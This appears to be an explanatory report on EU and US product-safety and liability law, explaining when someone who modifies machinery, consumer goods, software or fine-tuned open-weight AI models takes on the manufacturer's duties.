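# When modifying a product makes you its manufacturer: precedents in product law and what they imply for AI model weights

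## Who counts as a manufacturer, and what it means to modify a model

Product-safety law governs which goods a business may sell and what it must do before and after the sale. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. The rules start from the simple case in which a firm designs, checks and sells a product that then stays the same. But many products change after they are sold. Factories put new control software on old presses, workshops rebuild hospital scanners, and garages reprogram engines. In some of these cases, the law treats the modifier (a person or firm other than the original manufacturer that changes a product after its first supply) as if it had made the product. The same issue now arises for AI models because some developers publish them as files that anyone can download and retrain.

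### One responsible person

The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) sets out model clauses for these rules, which lawmakers copy into the acts for particular kinds of goods. Firms must comply with the act that covers their product, such as the one on toys, lifts or machinery, and not with the Decision itself. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes that repeating the Decision's wording keeps the separate acts consistent with one another.

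Under the template, a manufacturer is any person or company that makes a product, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A supermarket that sells a kettle under its own brand is therefore the kettle's manufacturer, even if a contract factory built it. The law holds the manufacturer responsible for the product's design, testing and documents.

The European Union's 2008 Decision leaves the assessment of a product to the manufacturer alone, because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail. Importers must check that the manufacturer has done the assessment, and distributors must check for the marking and the documents and handle the goods with care. Giving the manufacturer this role also gives an inspector one name and address to start from.

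The Decision extends this reasoning to alterations, so an importer or distributor that modifies a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The argument from knowledge only partly supports this rule, because a modifier knows the change better than anyone but may know little about the rest of the product and may never have seen the original design file.

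The Decision's clause also leaves out a factory that rebuilds its own press, since the factory neither imports nor distributes anything. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027, closes that gap. It covers anyone who makes a "substantial modification", the EU term for a later change large enough to make the modifier the manufacturer. It exempts non-professional users who alter a machine for their own use.

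Most of the duties attach to "placing on the market", the first supply of a product on the EU market in the course of business. A free product counts, although a hobbyist's occasional gift normally falls outside the course of business. Each unit in a product line, such as each kettle, has its own date of placing on the market and must meet the rules in force on that date. Later rule changes generally don't apply to that unit, but if a modification turns it into a legally new product, it must meet current requirements.

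### What the manufacturer has to do

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment, identifying what could go wrong in normal use and foreseeable misuse and deciding how to prevent it. For consumer goods too, *The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) In Practice*, from the legal directory Legal 500 (2026), lists an internal risk analysis among the duties that have applied since 13 December 2024. The results go into a technical file with the design and the test reports. For machinery, the manufacturer must keep this file for at least ten years and hand over source code if an authority needs it to check compliance.

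The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. It is stricter for more dangerous products. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, the makers of most machines carry out the procedure themselves. For machines on a list of high-risk categories, the maker must have a notified body, an independent organisation designated by the state, examine a sample design, a single machine or the firm's whole quality system. For machines on a second list, the maker may do its own assessment only if it has followed official technical standards that cover every relevant requirement.

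If the product passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance. It then adds the CE marking found on most European appliances, along with its name, its address and an identifying number.

Other duties continue after the sale. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product does not comply with the rules must correct it, withdraw it from shops and warehouses, or recall it from the people who already own it. If the product presents a risk, the manufacturer must also tell the authorities at once.

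A modifier who becomes the manufacturer inherits this list, but EU practice lets them reuse existing tests for aspects of the product that the change does not affect. The modifier has to show that those aspects are unaffected, and has to sign a new declaration either way. Showing this is fairly easy for someone who bolts a guard onto a press, but much harder where one change can affect everything the product does.

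### Regulation and liability

All the duties above are regulatory. Public authorities enforce them, and a firm can breach them even if nobody gets hurt. Liability, by contrast, determines who pays compensation after an injury, and the injured person brings the claim. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, that person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but not that the producer was at fault. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

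The two systems overlap. According to the 2008 Decision, manufacturers who market non-compliant goods are liable for the damage under the liability directive. Both systems also cover those who modify products. Germany's cabinet adopted a bill in December 2025 to implement the new directive. The bill makes anyone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, unless the defect lies wholly in a part that the modification did not affect (Kociok, 2026, *New German Product Liability Regime*).

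A modifier can still have regulatory duties without civil liability, or the reverse. A workshop that substantially modifies a machine and skips the conformity assessment has broken the regulation, even if the machine never injures anyone. A hobbyist who rebuilds a bench saw at home has none of the manufacturer's duties under the machinery regulation, but a visitor who loses a finger to the saw may still be able to sue under national negligence rules. Complete paperwork is not a full defence, because a court can still find the product defective.

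### Three legal responses to a change

Judging a change to a product requires a baseline to compare it with. In EU product law, the baseline is generally the original risk assessment. Fitting a faster motor to a press, for example, stays within the baseline if the maker foresaw that change and assessed its risks, but may count as a substantial modification if the maker never considered it. In US medical-device law, the baseline is the device's original specifications and intended use. In vehicle law, it is the configuration that the maker certified or an authority approved.

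Lawmakers have responded to departures from the baseline by treating the modifier as the manufacturer, requiring approval of the change, or banning the change outright.

| Regime | Response | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery (EU) | Modifier becomes manufacturer | From 20 January 2027 |
| Consumer products (EU) | Modifier becomes manufacturer | Since 13 December 2024 |
| Software and connected products (EU) | Modifier becomes manufacturer | In full from 11 December 2027 |
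| Medical devices (EU) | Refurbisher or relabeller can become manufacturer | Since 26 May 2021 |
| Medical devices (US) | Remanufacturer takes on manufacturer's duties; some changes also need clearance from the regulator | In force |
| Vehicles altered before first sale (US) | Alterer certifies the altered vehicle | In force |
| Vehicles built in stages (EU) | Authority approves each stage | Since 1 September 2020 |
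| Vehicle emissions controls (US) | Ban on removing or defeating them | In force |
| AI systems and models (EU) | Modifier can become "provider", the AI Act's counterpart of the manufacturer | In stages since 2025 |

Of the three responses, reassigning the duties costs the state the least. The modifier usually decides alone whether a change triggers the duties, and an authority may learn of it only after an accident. This is quick, but it depends on modifiers knowing the rule and applying it honestly to themselves. Under an approval system, an official reviews the change before the product reaches the road or the clinic, which takes time and adds fees. A ban removes the need to assess each change, but it suits only alterations with little legitimate use, such as fitting a device that switches off a car's exhaust treatment.

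### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

An AI language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs a large amount of text through the model, measures the errors in its predictions and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce them. After training, the numbers stay fixed and determine how the model responds to what a user types. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes this file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, copy or change the model.

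The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a new purpose. Fine-tuning normally costs far less than the original training, but adjusting every weight of a large model still takes more computing power than most organisations have. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026), a case study built around a Wisconsin state system for planning traffic at road works, gives this as the reason for using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing power. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

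The saving comes from simple arithmetic. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Let W₀ be one of them, with d rows and k columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Multiplied together, they form a table of the same shape as W₀. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the altered matrix is

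W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where r, the rank, is a small number and α sets how strongly the adapter acts. The original matrix holds d × k weights and the adapter only r × (d + k). For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that means 16,777,216 original weights. An adapter of rank 8 adds 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or about 0.39%.

An addition this small can still change what a model does. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, an adapter of rank 1 had 676,416 trained weights, 0.09% of the model. At two bytes per weight, it would fit in about 1.4 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. With it, the model answered all 128 questions correctly on one test and between 196 and 199 out of 200 on another. An otherwise identical adapter of rank 16 did no better, averaging 121.3 and 179.0. The researchers also trained an adapter directly on the base model. Without the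 adapter, the base model had used up its allowed output length on almost every question. With it, the model got at least 119 of the 128 and 193 of the 200 right. These are narrow tests of one skill and do not measure safety, but they show that the share of weights a modifier adds is a poor guide to how far the model's behaviour has moved. This matters for any law that tries to measure the size of a change.

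A modifier can distribute either the adapter alone or a merged model. The adapter is a small file that does nothing until a user combines it with the original model. To make a merged model, the modifier adds the product of the two thin matrices to the original weights once, and the altered model then takes no more compute to run than the original, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains. The merged file has the same layout as the original file, and the layout does not distinguish the modifier's work from the original developer's.

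### Four questions for every regime

Rules that look alike can work quite differently, so it helps to ask what triggers each rule, which duties it moves to the modifier, who is exempt, and where it fails.

Under the consumer-product rules that Legal 500 describes, a company that sells someone else's product under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if it has altered nothing. A company that modifies a product may take on the manufacturer's duties for the whole product or only part of it. Article 22 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in Springlex's copy (2024), limits those duties to the part that the modification affects, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. Exemptions often depend on who will use the result, so the machinery regulation exempts a hobbyist who modifies a bench saw but not a factory that modifies a press.

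One common weakness in these rules is that nobody can find the responsible person. EU law already requires someone inside the Union to answer for many imported goods. The Czech daily Hospodářské noviny reported in *Konec jedovatých hraček?* that for parcels from Chinese online marketplaces, this person is often missing or exists only on paper. The European Commission's planned European Product Act is meant to tighten checks on these representatives so that a traceable party based in the EU is responsible for every product, though its exact rules were still unclear at the time of the report.

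## Substantial modification in EU machinery and product-safety law

For years, EU law did not define how large a change had to be before the modifier became the manufacturer. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which governs machines until 20 January 2027, leaves the matter to guidance. According to the Commission's guide to the directive, no precise criteria could settle every case. The *Interpretationspapier zum Thema "Wesentliche Veränderung von Maschinen"* (2015), from Germany's labour ministry, BMAS, quotes that passage and then sets out its own method. In other countries, according to *Machine head* (Murphy, 2026), trade bodies, machine makers, installers and safety consultants judged for themselves which upgrades needed a new CE marking.

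The Commission also publishes the Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules in general. In the 2014 edition it went no further than stating that a heavily altered product "can" count as new. The 2022 edition has a firmer test, under which an altered product is new if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
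2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone then supplies the product on the EU market or, where the law for that product also covers first use, puts it into service.

In this field, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an exposed blade, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Fitting a longer blade to the same saw raises the risk but doesn't create a new hazard. The substantial-modification test doesn't cover ordinary repair, even if the spare part works better than the original because technology has improved. The Commission applies the same conditions to software updates.

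Many owners who alter their own equipment don't become its manufacturer, because they keep it and so don't meet the supply condition. Machinery is an exception. *Wesentliche Veränderungen von Produkten* (2023), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, explains that the 2006 directive also covers machines that a company builds for its own use, and therefore machines that it substantially modifies for its own use.

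In 2023, the EU wrote versions of this test into two binding regulations, one for consumer products and one for machinery. The two versions differ from the Blue Guide and from each other.

### The test for consumer products

The consumer version is Article 13 of the General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation 2023/988, which has applied since 13 December 2024 (EUR-Lex, 2026). A change "by physical or digital means" is substantial if it affects the product's safety and meets three criteria. The initial risk assessment must not have foreseen the change. The change must have altered the nature of the hazard, created a new hazard or increased the risk. Finally, consumers must not have made the change, or had it made on their behalf, for their own use.

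The last of these replaces the Blue Guide's condition about supply with an own-use exemption. A fitness centre that rebuilds its weight benches can become their manufacturer even though it never sells them, because its customers use them and the exemption therefore doesn't apply. A carpenter who rebuilds a bunk bed for a customer who asks does not become its manufacturer, because the carpenter acts on the consumer's behalf.

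The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) list apps and chatbots among the products the regulation covers, and count risks to mental health as safety risks. A firm that alters a consumer chatbot and offers the result to the public could therefore meet the test. However, the regulation only fills gaps left by other EU safety laws, so Article 13 does not apply to products that have their own, such as machinery. For artificial intelligence, the Commission expects the regulation to cover the safety risks of low-risk products.

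Article 13 is awkwardly worded about how much of the product the modifier is responsible for. The modifier takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the entire product if the substantial modification "has an impact on its safety". But a change with no impact on safety is not substantial, so on a literal reading the limit to one part would never apply. The European Commission avoids this result in its guidelines by asking whether the change affects the product as a whole, and it leaves the modifier to show that the change does not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

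Several of the duties that pass to the modifier are ongoing. The modifier must give consumers a way to complain (such as a telephone number or web page), investigate complaints and accident reports, and keep an internal register of them. If the product turns out to be dangerous, the modifier must warn consumers and notify the authorities through an online portal. For a small workshop, these duties may take more work than preparing the original safety file.

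### The machinery test, step by step

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023) sets a narrower test for machines. Under Article 3(16), a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of a series of conditions.

The change can be physical or digital, and it must come after the machine is first supplied or first used. Moving a machine is not enough by itself. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Transformation of machinery*, a guideline for the Dutch technology industry federation FME, give the example of a company that takes apart a production line and reassembles it unchanged in another EU country. The company should test the line again but has not modified it.

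Next, the original manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change. This gives the manufacturer considerable influence over what its customers can later do without becoming manufacturers themselves. But it may be hard for customers to find out which changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned, because the risk assessment is in its technical file. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen point out that customers have no right to that file, and that it may no longer exist for machines more than ten years old.

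The change must then affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. This criterion is close to the one in the Blue Guide, and the modifier needs a risk assessment to determine whether the change meets it.

The final condition has no counterpart in the Blue Guide. The new hazard or increased risk must require one of two kinds of remedy:

- guards or protective devices whose addition makes it necessary to modify the existing safety control system
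- additional protective measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength

The safety control system consists of the sensors, logic and switches that, for example, stop a machine when someone opens a gate. Suppose a factory adds a roller that could crush a hand. If a steel cover bolted over the roller is enough protection, the control system does not change and the modification is not substantial. If workers need regular access to the roller, and the factory has to fit a gate that stops it and add new logic to the safety controller, the modification is substantial. The stability condition would cover fitting a longer lifting arm that needs a heavier base.

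The test depends on what the hazard requires, so a factory cannot avoid it by not installing the gate. But some changes that make a machine more dangerous fall outside the definition. More noise, harmful fumes or heavier manual lifting may require ear protection, ventilation or a hoist, none of which is a guard connected to the safety controls or a measure for stability or strength. As the definition is worded, a modifier who creates only such risks does not become the manufacturer, however serious they are.

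### How the definition became narrower

The Commission's 2021 draft had a much broader definition. Under that draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2023), a change the manufacturer had not foreseen was substantial if the machine's compliance with the safety requirements "may be affected". The change did not need to create a hazard, and the draft did not mention guards, control systems or stability. Almost any unforeseen change to a moving part could have met that test, since it is hard to rule out every effect on compliance.

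The words "may be affected" echo a clause on importers and distributors in the EU's 2008 template for product laws. The draft extended that clause's test to everyone who works on a machine, including factories that work on their own machines.

No clear reason for the change is on the public record. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note on the Parliament's vote that April, mentions informal contacts between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission to reach an early agreement. Such talks are private, and the reasons for particular wording often go unpublished.

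German practice is a plausible model. The labour ministry (BMAS) first issued guidance on substantial modification in 2000 and revised it in 2015 with the help of the states' inspectors, accident insurers and the machine builders' association. Under the guidance, the modifier checks whether a change has created a new hazard or increased a risk, and then whether the machine's existing protection is still sufficient. If it is not, the modifier checks whether a "simple" protective device would remove the risk or reduce it enough. The modification is normally substantial only if no simple device can do so.

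A fixed guard is always simple in this sense. A movable guard or an electronic sensor is simple if it does not interfere significantly with the existing safety controls. It meets this condition if the controls were already designed to process its signal, or if all it does is bring the dangerous movement to a safe stop on its own. The EU definition makes the same distinction where it refers to modifying the existing safety control system.

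The EU definition is narrower than both the German method and the 2021 draft because it is limited to its two kinds of remedy. Under the German method, any risk that simple devices cannot reduce far enough makes the modification substantial, including a risk from noise or heavy lifting. A likely motive for the narrower definition is to spare factories a full reassessment for routine upgrades, though this is inferred from the result.

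### What the modifier takes on

Under Article 18 of the machinery regulation, a person who carries out a substantial modification of a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it. The modifier must "ensure and declare on its sole responsibility" that the machine meets the requirements, and must carry out the conformity assessment for its category. Murphy notes that an outside body must now be involved in assessing machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine-learning behaviour. A factory that replaces a conventional safety sensor with a self-evolving machine-learning system may therefore need an outside examination that the original machine never had.

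Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen compare the old machine to a donor of parts for a new one. The new machine must meet current requirements, so someone who modifies a twenty-year-old press may have to correct features that were lawful when it was built and are unrelated to the change. Having to correct them is often the most expensive consequence, and it gives factories a reason to stay below the threshold for substantial modification, for example by choosing a fixed guard where a gate would be more convenient.

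The modifier also has to assemble a technical file for a machine that someone else designed. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen suggest buying the original file under a confidentiality agreement, paying the original manufacturer to do part of the work, or reconstructing the missing information by measurement and testing. The original manufacturer can refuse to sell the file or may no longer exist.

The regulation limits these duties only if the machine belongs to an assembly, such as a production line, and the risk assessment shows that the modification affects the safety of that machine alone. The modifier is then responsible for that machine and not the whole assembly. Murphy describes the duties as covering only the modification and its effects on the rest of the machine. Article 18 does not limit them that far for a standalone machine, so the safer reading is that the modifier is responsible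 for the whole machine.

Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen illustrate the limit with a fifteen-year-old production line on which a robot replaces a worker who moved goods from one section to the next. The line's original manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The robot cell is new machinery with its own manufacturer, and the shortened conveyors on either side are part of the modification. The rest of the line can keep its old status if it has no safety-related connection to the new cell. The access routes and the emergency stop may create such a connection, so they need to be checked as well as the conveyors.

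Several parties may modify a complex production line over the years. Murphy expects their responsibilities to be hard to separate and recommends an overall risk assessment that covers all of them. Article 18 does not name a coordinator, so the line's owner usually has to settle that role by contract.

Employers still have duties when a modification is not substantial. EU workplace law requires equipment to be safe for the people who use it, whoever its manufacturer is. BMAS points out that employers in Germany must carry out a workplace risk assessment after every change to a machine. The Dutch guideline recommends keeping a "modification file" with the risk assessment, the test results and the reasons why the change was not substantial. After an accident, that file may be the employer's best evidence that it honestly assessed whether the change was substantial.

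### Dealers and private owners

Importers and distributors face a stricter rule than factories. Article 17 of the machinery regulation makes them manufacturers if they modify a machine already on the market so that its compliance "might be affected", which is close to the wording of the 2021 draft. A dealer who raises the top speed of a used saw before selling it may therefore become its manufacturer, although a factory that made the same change to its own saw might not. The stricter rule makes some sense because the dealer sells the saw to a buyer who may not know about the change.

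The own-use exemption for machinery covers only non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. A business cannot rely on it, even for a machine that never leaves its premises, because the EU Machinery Regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use.

The exemption is narrower than the one for consumer products, which also covers changes made on the consumer's behalf. Article 18 mentions only the user who carries out the modification. If a hobbyist pays a workshop to fit a larger motor to a bench saw, the hobbyist is not the manufacturer, but the workshop may be.

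Neither exemption passes to the product's next owner. A hobbyist might alter a saw for personal use and sell it to a neighbour two years later. The change was exempt when it was made, and a private sale is not a commercial supply, so the neighbour has a modified machine for which nobody has taken on the manufacturer's duties. The danger from one saw is small because only one household can use it at a time.

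### Three changes to a machine

Replacing a factory machine's worn motor with an identical one is a repair. Under the German method, a motor from a different maker is also acceptable if it has the same function and level of safety. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen accept a replacement gearbox that needs filler plates to fit, because calculations show it can handle the load.

One of their examples is replacing a safety controller, the computer that runs a machine's protective functions, because its maker no longer supports it. The new model does the same job but needs new software. They consider this more than a repair, because nobody has assessed the new program. The machine has no new hazard, so the modification is not substantial and the machine keeps its original manufacturer. However, the software counts as a safety component and needs a declaration of conformity from whoever wrote it.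 That requirement is less certain if the factory's own engineers write the program, because the regulation defines safety components as products that someone places on the market independently.

Replacing a fixed guard with a light curtain is harder to classify. A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a dangerous area, and the machine stops when a hand breaks one of them. Unlike the fixed guard, it does not physically keep hands out. If the press takes 0.3 seconds to stop and the hand moves at 2 metres per second, the hand travels another 60 centimetres, so a curtain any closer than that to the dangerous area leaves the worker exposed. The curtain also cannot stop a broken tool from flying out.

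If the manufacturer did not foresee the swap, the factory has probably increased a risk, and whether the modification is substantial depends on the safety controls. Under the German method, the curtain is a simple device if the controller already has a suitable input or if the curtain cuts the power by itself. The modification is then not substantial, provided the curtain reduces the risk enough. If the factory has to add new safety logic, for instance to switch the curtain off briefly while a pallet passes through, the control system has changed and Article 3(16) is likely to apply.

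Whether adding a safety device is a substantial modification depends as much on the machine's existing protection as on the device. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen describe a robot cell whose owner adds better fencing and a light curtain, with new software to let goods pass, after a worker walked in through the conveyor opening. They do not treat the modification as substantial because it removes no protection and increases no risk, although the new safety software still needs its own assessment.

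The third change is to rewrite the control software so that the machine runs faster. In another Dutch example, a warehouse wants to speed up a parcel sorter from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second. The manufacturer had designed the sorter and its safety measures for the higher speed, but had set the sorter to run slower to save energy and reduce wear. The manufacturer therefore foresaw the change, so it is not substantial, even though the sorter needs an additional motor.

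Now suppose the manufacturer had assessed the sorter only at 1.5 metres per second. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a parcel at 2.5 metres per second carries (2.5 ÷ 1.5)², or about 2.8 times, as much energy. This increases the risk, but the modification is not substantial if the existing safety nets can still catch a parcel. It is substantial if the frame needs bracing or if workers now need a gate wired into the safety controls. The program that sets the speed may contain no safety function, so a factory that checks only its safety software could miss a substantial modification.

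A digital change leaves no visible trace on the machine, a problem the new regulation partly addresses. From 20 January 2027, according to Murphy, machines must record interventions in their software, and a log of interventions and updates must remain available for five years after each upload. An inspector could then see that someone changed the sorter's speed, and when. The technical file must be kept for at least ten years, so the log of a change may disappear well before the file that describes the original machine.

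### Where the Dutch flowchart differs

The Dutch guideline presents the test as a flowchart of ten questions. A company first checks whether it is adding any new products that need their own declaration, then whether the work is only repair. The next questions are whether the change is physical or digital, whether it involves safety software, and whether the manufacturer foresaw it. A change the manufacturer did not foresee counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The last questions establish how much of an assembly the change affects.

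The flowchart has no question about the remedy. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen write that a substantial modification "typically" requires guarding or measures for stability, but under Article 3(16) a modification is substantial only if it requires such measures. Their approach therefore classifies more changes as substantial than the regulation does, as some of their own examples show.

| Change | Result under the Dutch flowchart | Result on the wording of Article 3(16) |
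|---|---|---|
| Foil wrapper adapted to take 60 kg rolls instead of 20 kg | Substantial, because lifting the rolls is a hazard | Probably not substantial, unless the machine needs strengthening |
| Larger engine on a gardening firm's mower | Substantial, because of noise, stress on the frame and a harder pull-start | Substantial if the frame needs strengthening; noise alone is not enough |
| Scissor lift converted from a screw drive to compressed air | Substantial, because of stored energy and loads that may sag | Depends on whether the lift needs new safety controls or measures for stability |
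| Robot in place of a worker on a production line | Substantial for the new cell and its connections | Substantial for existing machines if the new guards change their safety controls |

A company that follows the flowchart will sometimes do a full assessment that the law does not require, which costs money but carries little legal risk. Wrongly deciding that it is not the manufacturer is more serious, because the machine is then left without a valid declaration. For borderline cases, the Dutch approach is more cautious, while the German method is closer to the text on guards and control systems.

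### Accident data and the missing guide

There is little evidence on how often modified machines injure people, or on how many modifiers carry out the required assessment. The European Commission has hired a contractor to study accidents with high-risk machinery. According to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), national data are inconsistent, lack detail and are collected by different methods. The contractor could not use the European database that includes accidents outside work, because the database's structure was incompatible. Participants also asked for an investigation of whether the machine was at fault in each accident. The minutes give no figures for modified machines.

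Better reporting under the new regulation may not fill this gap. Member states must send the Commission accident data every five years, but they report it by category of machinery, such as a type of saw or press, and do not have to record whether someone had altered the machine. Without that information, nobody can compare accidents involving modified and unmodified machines or test whether the narrower definition has left dangerous changes unassessed.

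Enforcement is also weak. At the same meeting, the European Commission described the authorities that police product rules as under-resourced and announced plans to revise the law on market surveillance.

The Commission had still not issued official guidance on Article 3(16) in November 2026. It had promised a guide to the new regulation for the last quarter of the year and had assigned substantial modification to one of the working groups drafting it. On 5 November its expert group approved four chapters, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an online article by a seller of compliance software. The chapters cover cybersecurity and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. None covers substantial modification. When IBF Solutions updated its article on 11 November, ten weeks before the regulation was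 due to apply, the complete guide had no publication date.

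## Modified software under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Software makers already have the kind of official guidance that machine builders are still waiting for. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. The guidance has 84 pages and 67 examples, according to the security firm SCHUTZWERK's article *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including those of modifiers, apply from 11 December 2027.

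The Act covers software only if users receive a copy to run themselves. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a phone app is covered, but a web application that people use only through a browser generally is not. A firm that alters a program and offers it only through a website may therefore have no duties under the Act, although the same change to a downloadable version could make the firm its manufacturer.

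### One date for every copy

Software supplied digitally has one date of placing on the market for each version, whereas physical products such as kettles or presses have a separate date for each unit. This is because, according to the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a maker that offers a finished program has in effect produced a virtually infinite number of copies and supplied them all at once. The final guidance keeps the rule, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains.

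Suppose a company first sells version 1.0.0 on 1 January 2028. A copy that a customer buys two weeks later still counts as placed on the market on 1 January. So does version 1.0.1, unless the update is a substantial modification, in which case it counts as a new product with a new date. Builds with different components or features, such as a Windows build and a Linux build, are separate products from the start.

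So a company can apparently keep selling a version from before 11 December 2027 for years without meeting most of the Act's requirements, as long as it never substantially modifies that version.

### What makes a change substantial

Under Article 3(30), a change to a product already on the market is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's essential security requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The requirements, which cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, include protecting data against unauthorised changes and limiting the points where an attacker could try to get in (the "attack surface").

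This threshold is lower than the one for machinery, where a change must meet every condition on a list, including one about the protective measures it requires. Read literally, "affects compliance" could even cover a change that makes a program safer. The guidance avoids that result by focusing on risk. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, quotes the test for software updates, under which the manufacturer checks whether the update:

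- introduces new threat vectors (routes for an attack)
- makes new attack scenarios possible
- materially alters the risk profile, for example by making a known attack more likely
- changes the impact that a known attack could have

As the risk consultancy Thomas Murray notes, the size of a change does not determine whether it is a substantial modification. The version number does not determine this either. Adding one line can qualify, while rewriting half the program may not.

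### A login feature and a patch

Star, a technology consultancy, illustrates the test with an update that adds a "remember me" option to a login page. Before the update, users type their password each time. Afterwards, the device stores a token, a piece of data showing that the user has already logged in. Anyone who steals the token can enter the account without the password. The original risk assessment did not cover stolen tokens or hijacked sessions, so even this small update is a substantial modification. It probably would not be one if the manufacturer had planned the option from the start and assessed its risks.

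Star's contrasting example is a patch for faulty input validation. A program that fails to check what users type may let an attacker enter commands instead of, say, a name. The patch makes the program reject such input. The patch may involve a lot of technical work, but it is not a substantial modification because it adds no new purpose and no new exposure.

Most security updates, like this patch, are not substantial modifications. If every fix needed a new conformity assessment, manufacturers would have a reason to delay fixes while attackers exploited the flaws. But the Commission added a limit to the final text. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a security update can be a substantial modification if it takes the product's purpose beyond what the manufacturer foresaw, or if it creates or increases risks that the original assessment didn't cover. An update might do this by materially altering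 data flows or by adding an interface that outsiders can reach.

If a camera maker fixes a weak password check by moving it from the camera to the company's server, the camera starts sending login data over the internet to a computer that the risk assessment didn't cover. The fix is probably a substantial modification, even though it removes the old flaw. A manufacturer also can't avoid the test for substantial modification by shipping a new feature with a security fix, because under recital 39 of the Act (in Springlex's copy) it makes no difference whether the feature comes separately or in the same update.

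No authority reviews these decisions in advance. The manufacturer makes them for each release and must keep its risk assessment and technical documents up to date whatever it decides.

### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

Article 21 of the Act makes importers and distributors manufacturers if they substantially modify a product. Article 22 does the same for anyone else who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it on the market. A bank that rewrites part of a purchased program for its own staff doesn't become the manufacturer, because it doesn't supply the result to anyone else. The EU Machinery Regulation is stricter, and treats a factory that substantially modifies its own press as the manufacturer even if the press never leaves the factory.

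The modifier takes on a manufacturer's usual duties, from the risk assessment to the CE marking. It must also deal with vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use) and provide free security updates for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. For a small firm that customises other companies' programs, five years of maintenance may cost more than the initial paperwork. Fines for breaching the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the IT company noze.

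The Act limits a modifier's responsibility to the modified part and leaves the original manufacturer responsible for the rest, but software modifiers may find it hard to rely on this limit. A firm can easily show that the rest of a program is as secure as before if it adds a new colour scheme, but probably not if it changes the login system, because every other function depends on the login.

Under Article 69(2), the Act applies to products from before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. The reporting duties are an exception and already cover these products. Under the guidance, only the modified part of such a product has to comply. The owner of a twenty-year-old press has no such relief. A court could read Article 69(2) more strictly than the guidance does, because it makes the modified "products" subject to the Act and doesn't mention parts.

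### When open-source code reaches the market

Many programs contain free and open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, use, change and redistribute. Software counts as free and open-source under the Act only if its source code is publicly available, so software whose code is shown only to paying customers doesn't qualify, whatever its licence.

Free products can normally count as placed on the market, but under the guidance, open-source software published free of charge does not count unless the publisher makes money from it in certain ways.

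| What the publisher does | Status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Gives the software away, with a link for donations | Not a manufacturer |
| Gives the software away and sells optional training or support | Not a manufacturer for that reason alone |
| Charges for the software | Manufacturer |
| Makes donations a condition of access | Probably a manufacturer |
| Requires personal data for purposes such as advertising | Can be a manufacturer |
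| Uses the free software to make money from other products or services | Can be a manufacturer |
| Sells one version and gives another away, as a company | Manufacturer of the paid version, steward of the free one |
| Sells one version and gives another away, as an individual | Manufacturer of the paid version, no duties for the free one |

According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations*, the Act covers publishers if they charge more for technical support than it costs them to provide. This rule is more lenient than some readings of the Act suggest.

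An open-source software steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without placing it on the market itself. Under Article 24, a steward must have a documented security policy, handle and disclose vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. It does not carry out a conformity assessment or add a CE marking, and authorities can't fine it.

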